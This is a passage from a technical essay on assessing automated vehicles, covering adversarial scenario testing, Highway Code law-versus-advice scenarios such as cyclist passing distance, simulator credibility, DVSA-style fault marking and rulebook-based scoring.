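Searches for collisions are often less fair, because a program rewarded for every crash can steer another car into the vehicle at the last moment. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore search for crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. They judge this with computer models of such a driver, including the Fuzzy Safety Model from the UN regulation on lane keeping. That model would have avoided 88.7% of the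 crashes their program produced in city traffic, about twice the share for crashes produced by the best rival program.

But the result depends on the model. The Japanese industry's model would have avoided 79.7% of the same crashes, and only 73.8% were avoidable under all three models that Xiao and colleagues tried. At German roundabouts, the Fuzzy Safety Model's figure fell to 57.5%, partly because a model that only brakes has fewer ways to avoid vehicles approaching from the side. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a simpler test of whether a crash was avoidable, based on the two seconds before impact and an assumed braking limit of 6.5 m/s². It describes these as its own rough choices, not values from a validated standard.

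Searching only for crashes can also produce repetitive results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, first look for conflicts between road users, then try to turn them into collisions. They found up to 12 types of collision in a single run on Apollo, twice as many as earlier tools. The conflicts themselves may also be worth keeping as results for an assessor of good driving.

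### Scenarios in which law and advice differ

The law and the Highway Code's advice usually call for the same behaviour. A vehicle that stops for someone on a zebra crossing satisfies both, so the drive does not show whether it would have stopped for someone waiting on the kerb. To find out, the assessor has to create a situation in which the law permits something the Code advises against. Several of the Code's rules are suitable for this.

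| Situation | Legal requirement | Advice | Scenario that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing (Rule 195) | Give way to a pedestrian on the crossing | Give way to a pedestrian waiting to cross | A pedestrian waits on the kerb and does not step out |
| Queue ahead (Rules 174 and 192) | Keep out of a yellow box until the exit is clear, with some exceptions | Keep off a pedestrian crossing unless there is room to clear it | The queue ends just past a crossing with no yellow box |
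| Cyclists' waiting area at traffic lights (Rule 178) | Stop at the first line on amber or red | Keep out of the area at other times | The light is green but the junction is blocked |

The legal version of each scenario is also worth running. If a vehicle keeps yellow boxes clear but stops on pedestrian crossings, it can evidently judge whether there is room ahead, and probably nobody programmed it to follow the advice about crossings.

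Passing a cyclist takes more work to set up, because the vehicle chooses the passing distance and the assessor can control only how much room there is. A one-way street is a good place to start, since it has no oncoming traffic. Suppose that the cyclist's outer handlebar is 1.05 metres from the left kerb, the vehicle is 2 metres wide including its mirrors, and it needs 0.25 metres between itself and the far kerb (assumed figures). Then:

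largest possible clearance = street width − 3.3 metres

On a street 4.2 metres wide, the vehicle can pass with a gap of 0.9 metres, as it did on the wet afternoon. It needs a street at least 4.8 metres wide to leave the advised 1.5 metres. On a narrower street, it can pass without breaking a specific prohibition, but the advice is to wait.

| Variable | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Street width | 4.2 to 5.8 m, in steps of 0.2 m | Allows clearances of up to 0.9 to 2.5 m |
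| Cyclist's speed | 10, 18 and 25 km/h | A slower cyclist makes waiting more costly |
| Road surface | Dry and wet | Rule 163 advises more space in bad weather |
| Speed limit | 30 mph in every case | The 1.5-metre figure applies up to this speed |
| Street length | 200 m in every case | Long enough for waiting to cost time |

These widths cover nearly the whole range of passing distances recorded in *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), where a sensor on a bicycle measured 96 passes at between 0.88 and 2.47 metres. The average was 1.69 metres, and a third were closer than 1.52 metres. The sensor missed another 219 passes, apparently because they were too far away, so the true share of close passes is probably lower.

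The values give 54 cases, or 162 drives with three runs of each case. The assessor should write down the expected verdicts before running any drives.

| Street | What the vehicle does | Specific legal prohibitions | Advice in Rule 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 m, dry | Waits behind the cyclist | Pass | Pass |
| 4.2 m, dry | Passes at 0.9 m | Pass | Fail |
| 5.2 m, dry | Passes at 1.8 m | Pass | Pass |
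| 5.2 m, dry | Passes at 0.9 m | Pass | Fail |
| 5.2 m, dry | Waits for the whole street | Pass | Pass, with a note about slow progress |
| 5.2 m, wet | Passes at 1.5 m | Pass | Fail, because the advice is to leave more |

The legal column is the same in every row, so a test of specific prohibitions could not distinguish between these drives. A person would still need to review the passes at 0.9 metres, since a court might consider them careless.

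The test needs both the narrow street and the wide one. A vehicle that waits on both may just be overcautious, and one that passes on both, leaving 0.9 metres on the narrow street and 1.8 on the wide one, may simply be using whatever room there is. The most informative result is the width at which the vehicle switches from waiting to passing. A switch at about 4.8 metres in the dry suggests that it follows the advice, and the width should be greater in the wet. The street takes 40 seconds behind a cyclist at 18 km/h, instead of 16 at 28 mph, so this test should also expose a system that puts too much value on progress.

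Under Rule 129, which *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces, a driver on a road with double white lines must not cross a solid line on their own side to overtake a cyclist unless the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less and the road is clear. If the same cyclist is in a lane 3.6 metres wide beside such a line, a vehicle that stays in the lane can leave at most 0.55 metres between itself and the cyclist. To leave 1.5 metres, it has to cross the line by 0.95 metres.

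| Cyclist's speed | Stays in lane, passes at 0.55 m | Crosses the line, passes at 1.5 m | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | Legal, against the advice | Legal if the road is clear, follows the advice on clearance | Legal, follows the advice |
| 18 km/h | Legal, against the advice | Illegal, though it leaves the advised clearance | Legal, follows the advice |

"Legal" here again means that no specific prohibition applies. At 18 km/h, waiting is the only choice that satisfies both the law and the advice. If the vehicle squeezes past on its own side of the line, it leaves the cyclist less room than the advice recommends, and if it crosses the line to leave more room, it breaks the law. Crossing is arguably the safer of these two on an empty road, but the assessor should still record it as a breach of law.

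Experts do not all expect the same behaviour, which is another reason to fix the verdicts in advance. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) asked experts about an automated vehicle behind a cyclist. One expected it to overtake and cited the British 10 mph limit. Only one, the only expert with a background in automated vehicle law, stated outright that it should stay behind.

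Once the listed cases are done, an assessor can run a search program on the same street to look for drives that maximise a score of 1.5 metres minus the measured clearance. The program might find drives in which the vehicle misjudges the room beside a parked van, or passes too closely when another car is right behind it. It will also find drives that score highly only because the cyclist swerves just as the vehicle draws level. These swerve cases need a filter like the one Xiao and colleagues apply to crashes, because a driver who left 1.5 metres and lost half of it to a sudden swerve has not ignored the advice.

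## Showing that the simulator can be trusted

Every gap, speed and reaction in a virtual test comes from models of the road, the traffic and the vehicle. An assessor who records a fault when the simulated vehicle passes a cyclist at 1.4 metres assumes that the real vehicle would pass about as close.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. If the simulator is easier than the real world, it can give an assessor false confidence, because the vehicle passes in simulation but fails on the road. The difference can also create false alarms, in which the vehicle fails in simulation but would have driven well in reality.

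Small simulator errors matter more when testing whether a vehicle keeps an advised distance than when testing whether it collides. If a simulator places the vehicle 20 centimetres too far to the left, it will usually still be clear whether the vehicle hit a cyclist, but the result could easily be wrong about whether it left a 1.5-metre gap.

### What has to match

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six parts, any of which can be real or simulated. The examples here show how a mismatch between simulation and reality in each part could affect a check of whether a vehicle follows advice.

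| Part of the test | Possible mismatch | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Road and weather | The simulated street is 20 cm too wide | The vehicle seems able to leave 1.5 m when it could not |
| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate | The zebra crossing test omits the hardest cases |
| Sensing | The software receives the cyclist's exact position | The test cannot reveal misjudged distances |
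| The vehicle's estimate of its own position | The simulated estimate is perfect | The vehicle never drifts towards the cyclist |
| Steering, braking and grip | Wet tyres grip too well | A short gap behind a van looks safer than it is |
| Computer and driving software | The test computer is faster than the one in the car | The vehicle reacts too early |

The rule being tested determines which parts of the simulator matter. A check on the two-second gap needs accurate speeds and positions but no pedestrians. Testers can leave out a part, as the Michigan team did with sensing, but then they can't draw conclusions about it.

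Other people's behaviour is probably the hardest part to simulate accurately. A replayed recording of a cyclist follows the same line however close the vehicle comes, whereas a real cyclist might wobble or move towards the kerb. Of the 235 studies, 105 dealt with sensing and only 12 with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

Only one study in the survey measured people's behaviour in the same kind of encounter both in reality and in simulation. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, had 18 people cross in front of an automated vehicle at a real Spanish crossing and at a virtual copy of it. The vehicle approached at 30 km/h and braked either gently or twice as hard. In some runs, a light on the front turned green to show that it had detected the pedestrian.

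Without the light, participants were more cautious in virtual reality. They let the vehicle come closer before deciding to cross and reported feeling less safe. With the light on, these differences mostly disappeared, though participants in virtual reality still watched the vehicle for longer and walked slightly more slowly.

If a tester based simulated pedestrians on the virtual sessions without the light, those pedestrians would step out later than real people do. That could make a zebra crossing test too easy by giving the vehicle more time to stop. It could also make the test too hard if the vehicle classified hesitant pedestrians as not wanting to cross. The experiment, with eighteen people at one crossing, is too small to provide a correction for this delay, but it is a good reason not to assume that people in headsets behave as they would on the street.

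### The same encounter on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared a simulator with a test track in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, a car running Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on.

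They simulated 1,294 versions and classed a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven versions and ran them on the track 23 times in all, using a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

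The simulator was useful for finding danger, and in one of the five runs the car hit the dummy. But the simulator gave false confidence once, and the error was serious. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first.

The distances matched much less closely than the verdicts. In the published figures for the 23 track runs, the closest distances on the track and in simulation differed by a median of 2.4 metres. They were within 0.2 metres of each other in only three runs. The car usually kept further away on the track, so this simulator erred mostly on the side of false alarms.

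Some of the difference had causes outside the simulator. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so its timing varied, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely. The team used a January 2019 version of Apollo, and a modern simulator might do better. A steady overtake should also be easier to reproduce than an encounter with a hesitating pedestrian. Still, a simulator with errors this large would be useless for deciding whether a vehicle left a cyclist 1.5 metres of space.

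More recent research has not settled how much such errors affect verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues group the measurements in the 235 studies they reviewed into four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and only three used all four. Even those three may not have traced a sensing error through to a change in the verdict. More realistic camera images may not change how the vehicle drives, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the vehicle is close to a threshold.

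### Why repeated runs differ

A simulated test can give different results even when nobody changes anything. Fremont and colleagues simulated the conditions recorded in four of their track runs, five times each. The five simulated paths for each run were close together but not identical. By a measure that averages differences in position and timing over the whole path, the simulations differed from one another by 0.17 to 0.37, and from the real drive by 0.90 to 1.39.

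Their simulator was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs. That connection was asynchronous, meaning that neither program waited for the other, so a steering or braking command can arrive late if the computer is briefly busy. At 28 mph, the vehicle travels another 1.25 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

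To measure repeatability, the assessor should run the same concrete scenario many times with the same software and settings, then report the spread of the gaps and how often the verdict changes. A few runs are not enough. Suppose that a vehicle passes a cyclist too closely in one run out of ten. The chance that three independent runs all look fine is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Three runs per case, the number the Michigan team used, would therefore miss this fault 73% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 runs. An assessor who cannot do that many runs for every case could concentrate the extra runs on cases near a threshold.

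Making the simulator wait for the driving software at each step would remove some of the variation. This helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it can also hide one. If the real vehicle has small delays, a simulator without them will repeat one possible outcome and never show the others. Fremont and colleagues point out that widely varying results may be a warning that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

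Repeating a simulation also cannot correct an error that is the same in every run. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of the stopping distance, but that estimate will be too short.

### Assessing credibility

Regulators use the term "credibility assessment" for the process of justifying reliance on a simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) summarises draft provisions for assessing manufacturers' virtual tests, which were already part of the work on the new UN regulation in July 2024. The regulation is now number 185, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that its draft guidance covers frameworks for simulation credibility. The guidance is not final; its drafters were still revising it in September 2026, and a vote was expected in March.

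The UN's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving, published in 2023, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. They also ask for a justification whenever someone relies on the simulator outside the scenarios used for that comparison, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. Applied to passing distance, and combined with the survey's own recommendations, this suggests the following steps:

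1. **State the claim.** For example, when the vehicle passes a cyclist on a dry, straight street at up to 30 mph, the simulated gap is within 0.2 metres of the real one.
2. **Collect physical runs.** These should include gaps close to 1.5 metres, and nobody should have used them to build or tune the simulator.
3. **Simulate the same runs.** The driving software and the assertion should be the same as on the track.
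4. **Compare gaps and verdicts.** False confidence and false alarms need separate counts, because an overall agreement rate can hide a simulator that misses most of the real faults.
5. **Set limits.** A comparison on a dry road does not justify using the simulator for wet ones without further evidence.
6. **Check again after changes.** A new sensor, an update to the driving software or a new version of the simulator may invalidate part of the comparison.

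Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that its set procedure allows idealised sensing. A good virtual result under those conditions is evidence of how the car responds to a cyclist it has detected, but not of whether it would detect one in low sun.

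Comparing two simulators with each other is a weaker test than comparing one with physical runs, because both may use the same mistaken assumption about tyres or pedestrians and so produce the same wrong result.

### A simulated gap of 1.6 metres

Suppose that a simulated vehicle passes a cyclist at 28 mph on a dry street, leaving 1.6 metres. The physical comparisons show that the simulator's error is at most 0.2 metres either way. The real gap could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 metres, a range that includes the advised minimum of 1.5, so the assessor can't tell whether the vehicle followed the advice.

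| Simulated gap | Possible real gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1.6 to 2.0 m | Follows the advice |
| 1.6 m | 1.4 to 1.8 m | Unresolved |
| 1.4 m | 1.2 to 1.6 m | Unresolved |
| 1.2 m | 1.0 to 1.4 m | Goes against the advice |

With this simulator, a gap of at least 1.7 metres is a clear pass and a gap below 1.3 metres is a clear failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly suggest that a verdict may have to remain unresolved when a plausible error could change it. The best next step for an unresolved case is to run it on a track with a dummy cyclist and measure the gap directly.

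The assessor can estimate how likely a breach is, but the estimate depends on what "±0.2" means. If every error in the range is equally likely, the real gap has a one in four chance of being below 1.5 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve and 95% of them are within 0.2 metres, the chance is about one in six. Both chances are too high to ignore if the vehicle passes cyclists all day.

It also matters whether the simulator's error is constant or varies. If track runs show that the simulator always overstates the gap by 0.15 metres, the assessor can subtract that from a simulated gap of 1.6 metres and get 1.45 metres, which is a failure. If the gap varies at random from one pass to the next, an average of 1.6 metres is not enough, because leaving one cyclist 1.8 metres does not make up for leaving another 1.4.

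Counting unresolved cases as passes would risk false confidence, but counting them as failures would penalise some good driving. When nobody can run a physical test, failure seems the better default for cases involving cyclists. It would also reward developers for improving their simulators, because with a simulator error of 0.05 metres, a vehicle would need to leave only 1.55 metres to pass clearly.

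Less accurate simulators can still be used to compare versions of the driving software. If one version leaves a gap of 1.6 metres and the next leaves 1.2 metres in the same simulated scenario, the update has probably made the vehicle pass closer, because a constant error would affect both results equally.

### Who runs the test

Independent teams can freely run virtual tests on open-source systems such as Apollo and Autoware, but commercial developers are usually more protective of their software. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) therefore assumes that developers will not give an assessor a model of their vehicle, or even detailed test results.

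In their procedure, the developer proposes the tests and the assessor checks that they cover the operating limits. The developer then runs them, mostly in simulation, and reports each result only as "fail", "acceptable", "fair" or "good". The assessor physically repeats tests with missing or suspicious results, and some others as spot checks. If the assessor gets a worse result than the developer reported, the developer receives a non-conformity, a formal notice that something needs improvement. The vehicle fails that test only if the result is below the minimum.

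This protects trade secrets, but it limits what the assessor can find out. The assessor cannot tell from a grade of "acceptable" for passing cyclists whether the gap was 1.51 or 1.69 metres, and so cannot apply the reasoning about error in the previous example. The assessor also needs to make many spot checks. If a developer's results are wrong for one test in ten, six randomly chosen checks have a 47% chance of including at least one wrong result, and 20 checks have an 88% chance.

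In the paper's invented example, the assessor repeats six of 14 tests and gets a worse result than the developer in three of them. The procedure still accepts the developer's grades for the eight tests that nobody repeated. An assessor who found half of the checked results too favourable should surely stop relying on the unchecked ones until the developer explained the difference. De Gelder and Op den Camp do leave open how to prove that simulations and a limited number of physical tests together give a reliable evaluation.

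There are other ways to divide the work, each with a different cost:

| Arrangement | What the assessor controls | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer simulates and reports grades | The physical spot checks | The assessor cannot examine most results |
| The developer simulates cases that the assessor chooses, and hands over the recordings | The cases and the scoring | The developer still controls the simulator |
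| The assessor runs the developer's software in its own simulator | The cases, the simulator and the scoring | The developer must share its software, and the assessor needs the skill to run it properly |
| The assessor tests only physically | The whole test | Time and cost allow few cases |

The last of these is expensive. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up a single scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs. For advice about distance, the second arrangement looks like a reasonable compromise, because the developer keeps its software and the assessor gets the positions of the vehicle and the cyclist, which are all that a black-box check of the gap requires. The assessor should choose the cases after the developer has fixed the software version, so that nobody can tune the vehicle to them.

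The developer still does most of the testing under the new UN rules. The global technical regulation adopted alongside Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to carry out virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The main change since 2020 is that regulators have begun to set out how to assess the manufacturer's simulator as well as the vehicle.

A UN workshop has also discussed allowing virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other vehicle regulations. It considered a proposal from Britain and the European Commission based on Regulation 185, among others. GlobalAutoRegs lists issues the workshop left open, including what qualifications authorities and testing bodies should have, how to define levels of credibility, and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins.

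## Scoring one drive and deciding which breaches to excuse

Each simulated drive produces a list of checks that the vehicle passed or failed. The list does not show how serious each failure was, and it includes breaches that a careful driver might have committed on purpose. British driving examiners face both problems, so their marking scheme is a good place to start.

### How an examiner marks a human

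The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs driving tests in Great Britain. Under its *Guide to assessment and marking*, examiners compare what the candidate did with a defined outcome, then grade any departure by its extent and the circumstances.

| Grade | Definition | Example for following distance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth recording | An insignificant departure that does not compromise safety | None given | None |
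| Driving fault | Falls short of a safe and competent driver's standard | Not keeping the full separation distance | 16 or more fail the candidate |
| Serious fault | Potentially dangerous, or a breach of the law | So close that there is little margin for error | One fails the candidate |
| Dangerous fault | Actual danger to people or property | Dangerously close, so the examiner may have to act | One fails the candidate |

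A candidate can therefore make 15 driving faults and still pass. On the wet afternoon, the one-second gap behind the van looks like a serious fault, which alone would have failed the vehicle.

These grades don't match the Highway Code's division between law and advice. Breaking the law is by definition a serious fault, but ignoring advice can fall into any of the four grades, depending on how much danger it creates. So an examiner can fail someone for ignoring a "should" rule without deciding whether a court would call the driving careless.

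Examiners treat a fault as at least serious if it alone would justify failing an otherwise perfect drive. They don't record a fault if it were the candidate's sixteenth driving fault and they still couldn't justify the fail. A computer could imitate this by giving each check two thresholds. On a dry road, for instance, it might record any gap below two seconds and treat a gap below 1.2 seconds as serious. The 1.2-second threshold is invented, because DVSA gives examiners descriptions and training, not figures.

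An assessor also needs to check the expected behaviour against the Code. At a zebra crossing, DVSA expects candidates to slow down and be prepared to stop if someone is waiting, which is slightly weaker than Rule 195's advice to give way. The assessor could use DVSA's grades but take the expected behaviour from the Code.

Repetition can turn a driving fault into a serious one. DVSA does not consider a candidate competent to pass if they habitually make the same mistake throughout the test. Repetition matters even more for software, because a system that leaves a short gap once will probably do so whenever the same situation comes up, while a nervous learner's late mirror check may be a lapse.

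The allowance of 15 faults does not transfer so easily, because it depends on the length of the drive. According to DVSA's *Car driving test*, a car test takes 38 to 40 minutes, including at least 30 minutes of driving. Fifteen faults in 30 minutes is one every two minutes. The same allowance would be far too generous for a 20-second scenario and very strict for a week of simulated traffic.

### What driverless pilots have to show

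DVSA has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle designs, to adapt the examiners' framework into behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. According to the government's 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the agencies will first use these to assess applications for commercial pilots, and the department expects the competencies to support full authorisation later.

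The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what applicants need. The vehicles run without a safety driver, so they need a special order exempting them from rules they cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The applicant has to show that:

- the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- it can perform the whole driving task safely and lawfully, with nobody controlling or monitoring it
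- a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, supports these claims
- the company manages safety properly for as long as the pilot lasts
- the operator can deal with breakdowns, passengers, cyber attacks and incidents, and any remote staff only advise the system.

Officials audit the company's processes, assess the safety case and then run spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They use the competencies and an assessment of the company's simulator to support this work. An applicant can propose a different form of assessment but has to explain why the usual one is unsuitable and how the alternative is equivalent.

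The guidance mentions the competencies without listing them or giving any marks. A developer cannot tell whether anything like the 15-fault allowance applies, or how much it would matter that a vehicle drove past a woman waiting at a zebra crossing. *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications*, from the British standards body BSI, provides a common way of describing such skills, which should make it easier for developers and approval agencies to discuss the same behaviour. They would still have to agree how well the vehicle must perform.

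Once a pilot is running, the operator must report safety-relevant events, some within 24 hours. The Department for Transport gives collisions and traffic infractions as examples. Passing cyclists at 0.9 metres would not be a collision, and would be an infraction only if someone judged it careless, so pre-launch tests may be the best chance of catching it.

### Five criteria for a scoring program

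Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how a computer could score the tests. They worked at Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre, on a database of scenarios for vehicle approval. They think reviewing every result by hand would be too slow and too subjective to be the main method.

The rules are either prescriptive or risk-based. Under a prescriptive rule, the vehicle fails after a single breach. A risk-based rule gives each bad outcome a severity level and allows that outcome if it is rare enough for its severity.

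| Criterion | Type of rule | How one drive scores |
|---|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive | Any collision is a fail if everyone else behaved reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based | The severity depends on how bad any collision was |
| Obey traffic rules | Both | A breach is a fail if everyone else behaved reasonably, and otherwise gets a severity level |
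| Leave reasonable safety margins | Risk-based | A breach gets a severity level, always lower than a collision's |
| Behave considerately | Risk-based | A breach gets a severity level |

The criterion about unreasonable behaviour covers precautions that human drivers take almost without thinking, such as not stopping just past a blind bend, even though anyone who ran into them there would be at fault. Even a good driver sometimes cannot avoid a crash that someone else causes, so a rule against all such crashes would fail good systems as well as bad ones.

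Safety margins are risk-based for a related reason. Myers and Saigol point out that drivers sometimes follow a little too closely to avoid braking harshly, and that a short gap is better than a collision. When a car cuts in 10 metres ahead at 30 mph, as in the earlier example, the vehicle has to drop back about 17 metres to restore a two-second gap. If it drops back gently, at 2 metres per second, it will be in breach for more than eight seconds, even though the other car caused the breach. A prescriptive rule would fail the vehicle immediately and encourage the developer to make it brake hard, which would reduce the safety margin for the vehicle behind.

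Consideration is harder still to turn into fixed rules. If the vehicle brakes gently for a hazard that humans cannot see yet, the driver behind may find this confusing or rude, although it may keep traffic moving more smoothly. Myers and Saigol are prepared to accept some behaviour that seems confusing or rude in return for the benefits.

Their grouping seems too lenient for close passes, though. The vehicle on the wet afternoon could have waited instead of passing the cyclist at 0.9 metres. Myers and Saigol already separate forced breaches of traffic rules from unforced ones, and an assessor could do the same for passing distance. An unforced close pass would then fail, and one that followed a sudden swerve by the cyclist would get a severity level.

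The severity scale also needs extending. As an example, Myers and Saigol use four levels from an existing car safety standard, from cosmetic damage to life-threatening or fatal injuries. A close pass without contact would rank below all four. DVSA's grades could cover the lower end, because they were designed for driving where usually nothing goes wrong.

Under this scheme, a single drive can therefore produce a fail but never a complete pass. A drive without a fail shows only that the vehicle broke no prescriptive rule, and the severity levels mean little until the assessor combines them over many drives.

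### Ten traits or three experts

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues at Imperial College London (2024) start from the character of the driver. Their paper, *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, proposes a grid with driving skills as rows and ten traits as columns: awareness, discernment, adaptability, patience, anticipation, caution, roadmanship, responsiveness, communication and coordination. Each cell contains the measurements for one skill and one trait. The assessor combines these into a score for each skill and then a score for the whole system.

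One of their examples is a vehicle that parks across two bays. The driver is plainly not competent, but no measure based on time to collision would detect the fault. When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist, an assessor might measure caution by the passing distance, anticipation by how early the vehicle slows, and patience by how long it will follow the cyclist before passing.

The grid helps find gaps in a test, since an empty column for patience would show that nobody had planned to measure it. But it cannot yet produce a verdict, because Reddy and colleagues have not set the thresholds, which they want to derive from data on optimal driving. They also leave demonstrating the measures in simulation to future work. A single error could lower several scores, because a close pass shows poor caution, discernment and roadmanship. DVSA forbids examiners to mark the same error twice, and the grid would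 need a similar rule.

In *ViSTA*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2021) leave the final decision to people. Their team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built ViSTA to test Apollo in a simulator for an international competition. A program first computes measures such as clearance, time to collision and speeding. At least three experts then review the results and the vehicle's behaviour, and decide by consensus or vote. Their decision stands even if it contradicts the computed result.

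The experts can record an immediate failure, which fails the test case, or a non-conformity, which lets it pass with conditions. A collision counts as an immediate failure. Tailgating, needless swerving and needless braking are non-conformities.

The four schemes would treat the gap behind the van quite differently.

| Scheme | Likely result for a one-second gap in the rain | Main point left open |
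|---|---|---|
| DVSA | Serious fault, so the vehicle fails | How short a gap leaves "little margin for error" |
| Myers and Saigol | A severity level, but no verdict from one drive | Whether the gap also amounts to careless driving, and so breaks a traffic rule |
| Reddy and colleagues | Low scores for caution and anticipation | All the thresholds |
| Piazzoni and colleagues | Non-conformity, so a pass with conditions | Whether the experts take a stricter view |

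Experts can assess situations that nobody foresaw when writing the checks. In one of the ViSTA scenarios, another vehicle ignored Apollo's right of way and Apollo braked, apparently because it had predicted a collision. A program that checked only for crashes would have passed the drive, but Piazzoni and colleagues noticed that Apollo had braked more sharply than necessary, which put it at risk of being hit from behind.

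Experts would have 2,169 drives to score if the Michigan team's list of 723 cases were run three times each. If three experts each spent one minute on every drive, they would need about 108 hours in total, and they would have to start again after each software update. Two panels might also disagree about the same drive. Experts are better used on the drives where a fixed rule is most likely to be wrong, including those where the vehicle may have had a reason to break a rule.

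### When breaking a rule may be right

The Law Commissions raised three such cases in their first consultation, which ran from November 2018 to February 2019. They asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed a speed limit within accepted tolerances, or edge through pedestrians, creeping towards them in the expectation that they will move.

Their analysis of the 178 responses, also called *Automated vehicles* and published in June 2019, reports considerable concern about vehicles edging through groups of pedestrians, including the view that this should never happen. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, wanted vehicles always to stop for people in the carriageway, and argued that existing offences could deal with pedestrians who obstruct traffic. The government's advisory committee on disabled people's transport said that shared streets cause unease because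 they rely on eye contact between drivers and pedestrians, and it did not want automated vehicles to repeat the problem. Edging forward has the same weakness, because it works only if the pedestrian notices the vehicle and can move.

A vehicle that never moves while anyone is in front of it could be stuck outside a football ground for an hour. An assessor can therefore excuse a vehicle for creeping forward at walking pace if tests show that it always stops well short of a pedestrian who stays put, because this signals that it needs room without threatening anyone. A vehicle that keeps moving towards that pedestrian should not be excused, however bad the traffic is.

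The pavement case is unusual because the advice is stricter than the law. Under Rule 145 of the Highway Code, drivers must not drive on a pavement except to reach property lawfully or in an emergency. Rule 219, on making way for emergency vehicles, advises drivers to avoid mounting the kerb. A vehicle that puts two wheels on an empty pavement to let an ambulance through may therefore be within the law, if the emergency exception covers it, but still go against the advice. An assessor should at least check whether it could have pulled in somewhere else.

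Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that police and prosecutors use their discretion over minor offences, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit, and never learn about most of them. An automated vehicle records its own speed, so even a small excess is identifiable. DVSA also allows examiners some discretion, but tells them that the tolerance over any limit must be quite small.

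Assessors have good reason to keep the speeding tolerance small for software, because if a test always forgives 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, a developer can set the vehicle to cruise at 33. Briefly exceeding the limit to get clear of an oncoming car during an overtake is easier to defend, although the assessor should ask why the overtake needed the extra speed.

The Law Commissions wanted developers and regulators to work together on adapting the road rules, including guidance on vague terms and possible additions to the Highway Code. They did not try to list exceptions at this stage. Some respondents also wanted a fixed minimum passing distance for each type of road user, which would reduce the need for discretion.

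Reed and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, because nobody can write one for every combination of weather, traffic and human behaviour. They also don't trust a system to learn the right exceptions from examples alone, because its training data could never cover everything and it could not justify its choices after a crash. They want to combine specific rules with an *ethical goal function*, which would guide the vehicle when the rules are insufficient. A goal function gives each possible outcome a value, and the software chooses the action with the best expected value. A vehicle could then break a rule if obeying it seemed likely to cause more harm.

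Government bodies would define the function with input from citizens and other interested parties. It could vary between regions and change over time, and developers could still give their vehicles different driving styles within it.

This has the advantage of putting the decision about acceptable breaches in public hands, but it makes the breaches less predictable for other road users. Reed and colleagues accept that those road users rely on predictable behaviour, and cite a study by Goodall which found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Their example of discretion is a driver who goes through a red light to make way for an ambulance. This conflicts with Rule 219, under which drivers should comply with all traffic signs while letting the ambulance pass.

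A goal function also has to put different harms on a common scale so that the software can trade one against another. Most citizens could say whether a cyclist's safety matters more than a short delay, but far fewer could say how many seconds of delay ten centimetres of passing distance is worth.

### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* avoids that exchange rate by putting the rules in order. Censi and colleagues proposed the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero meaning no violation. When the rules form a single ranked list, the comparison between two drives is:

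drive A is better than drive B if A has the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ

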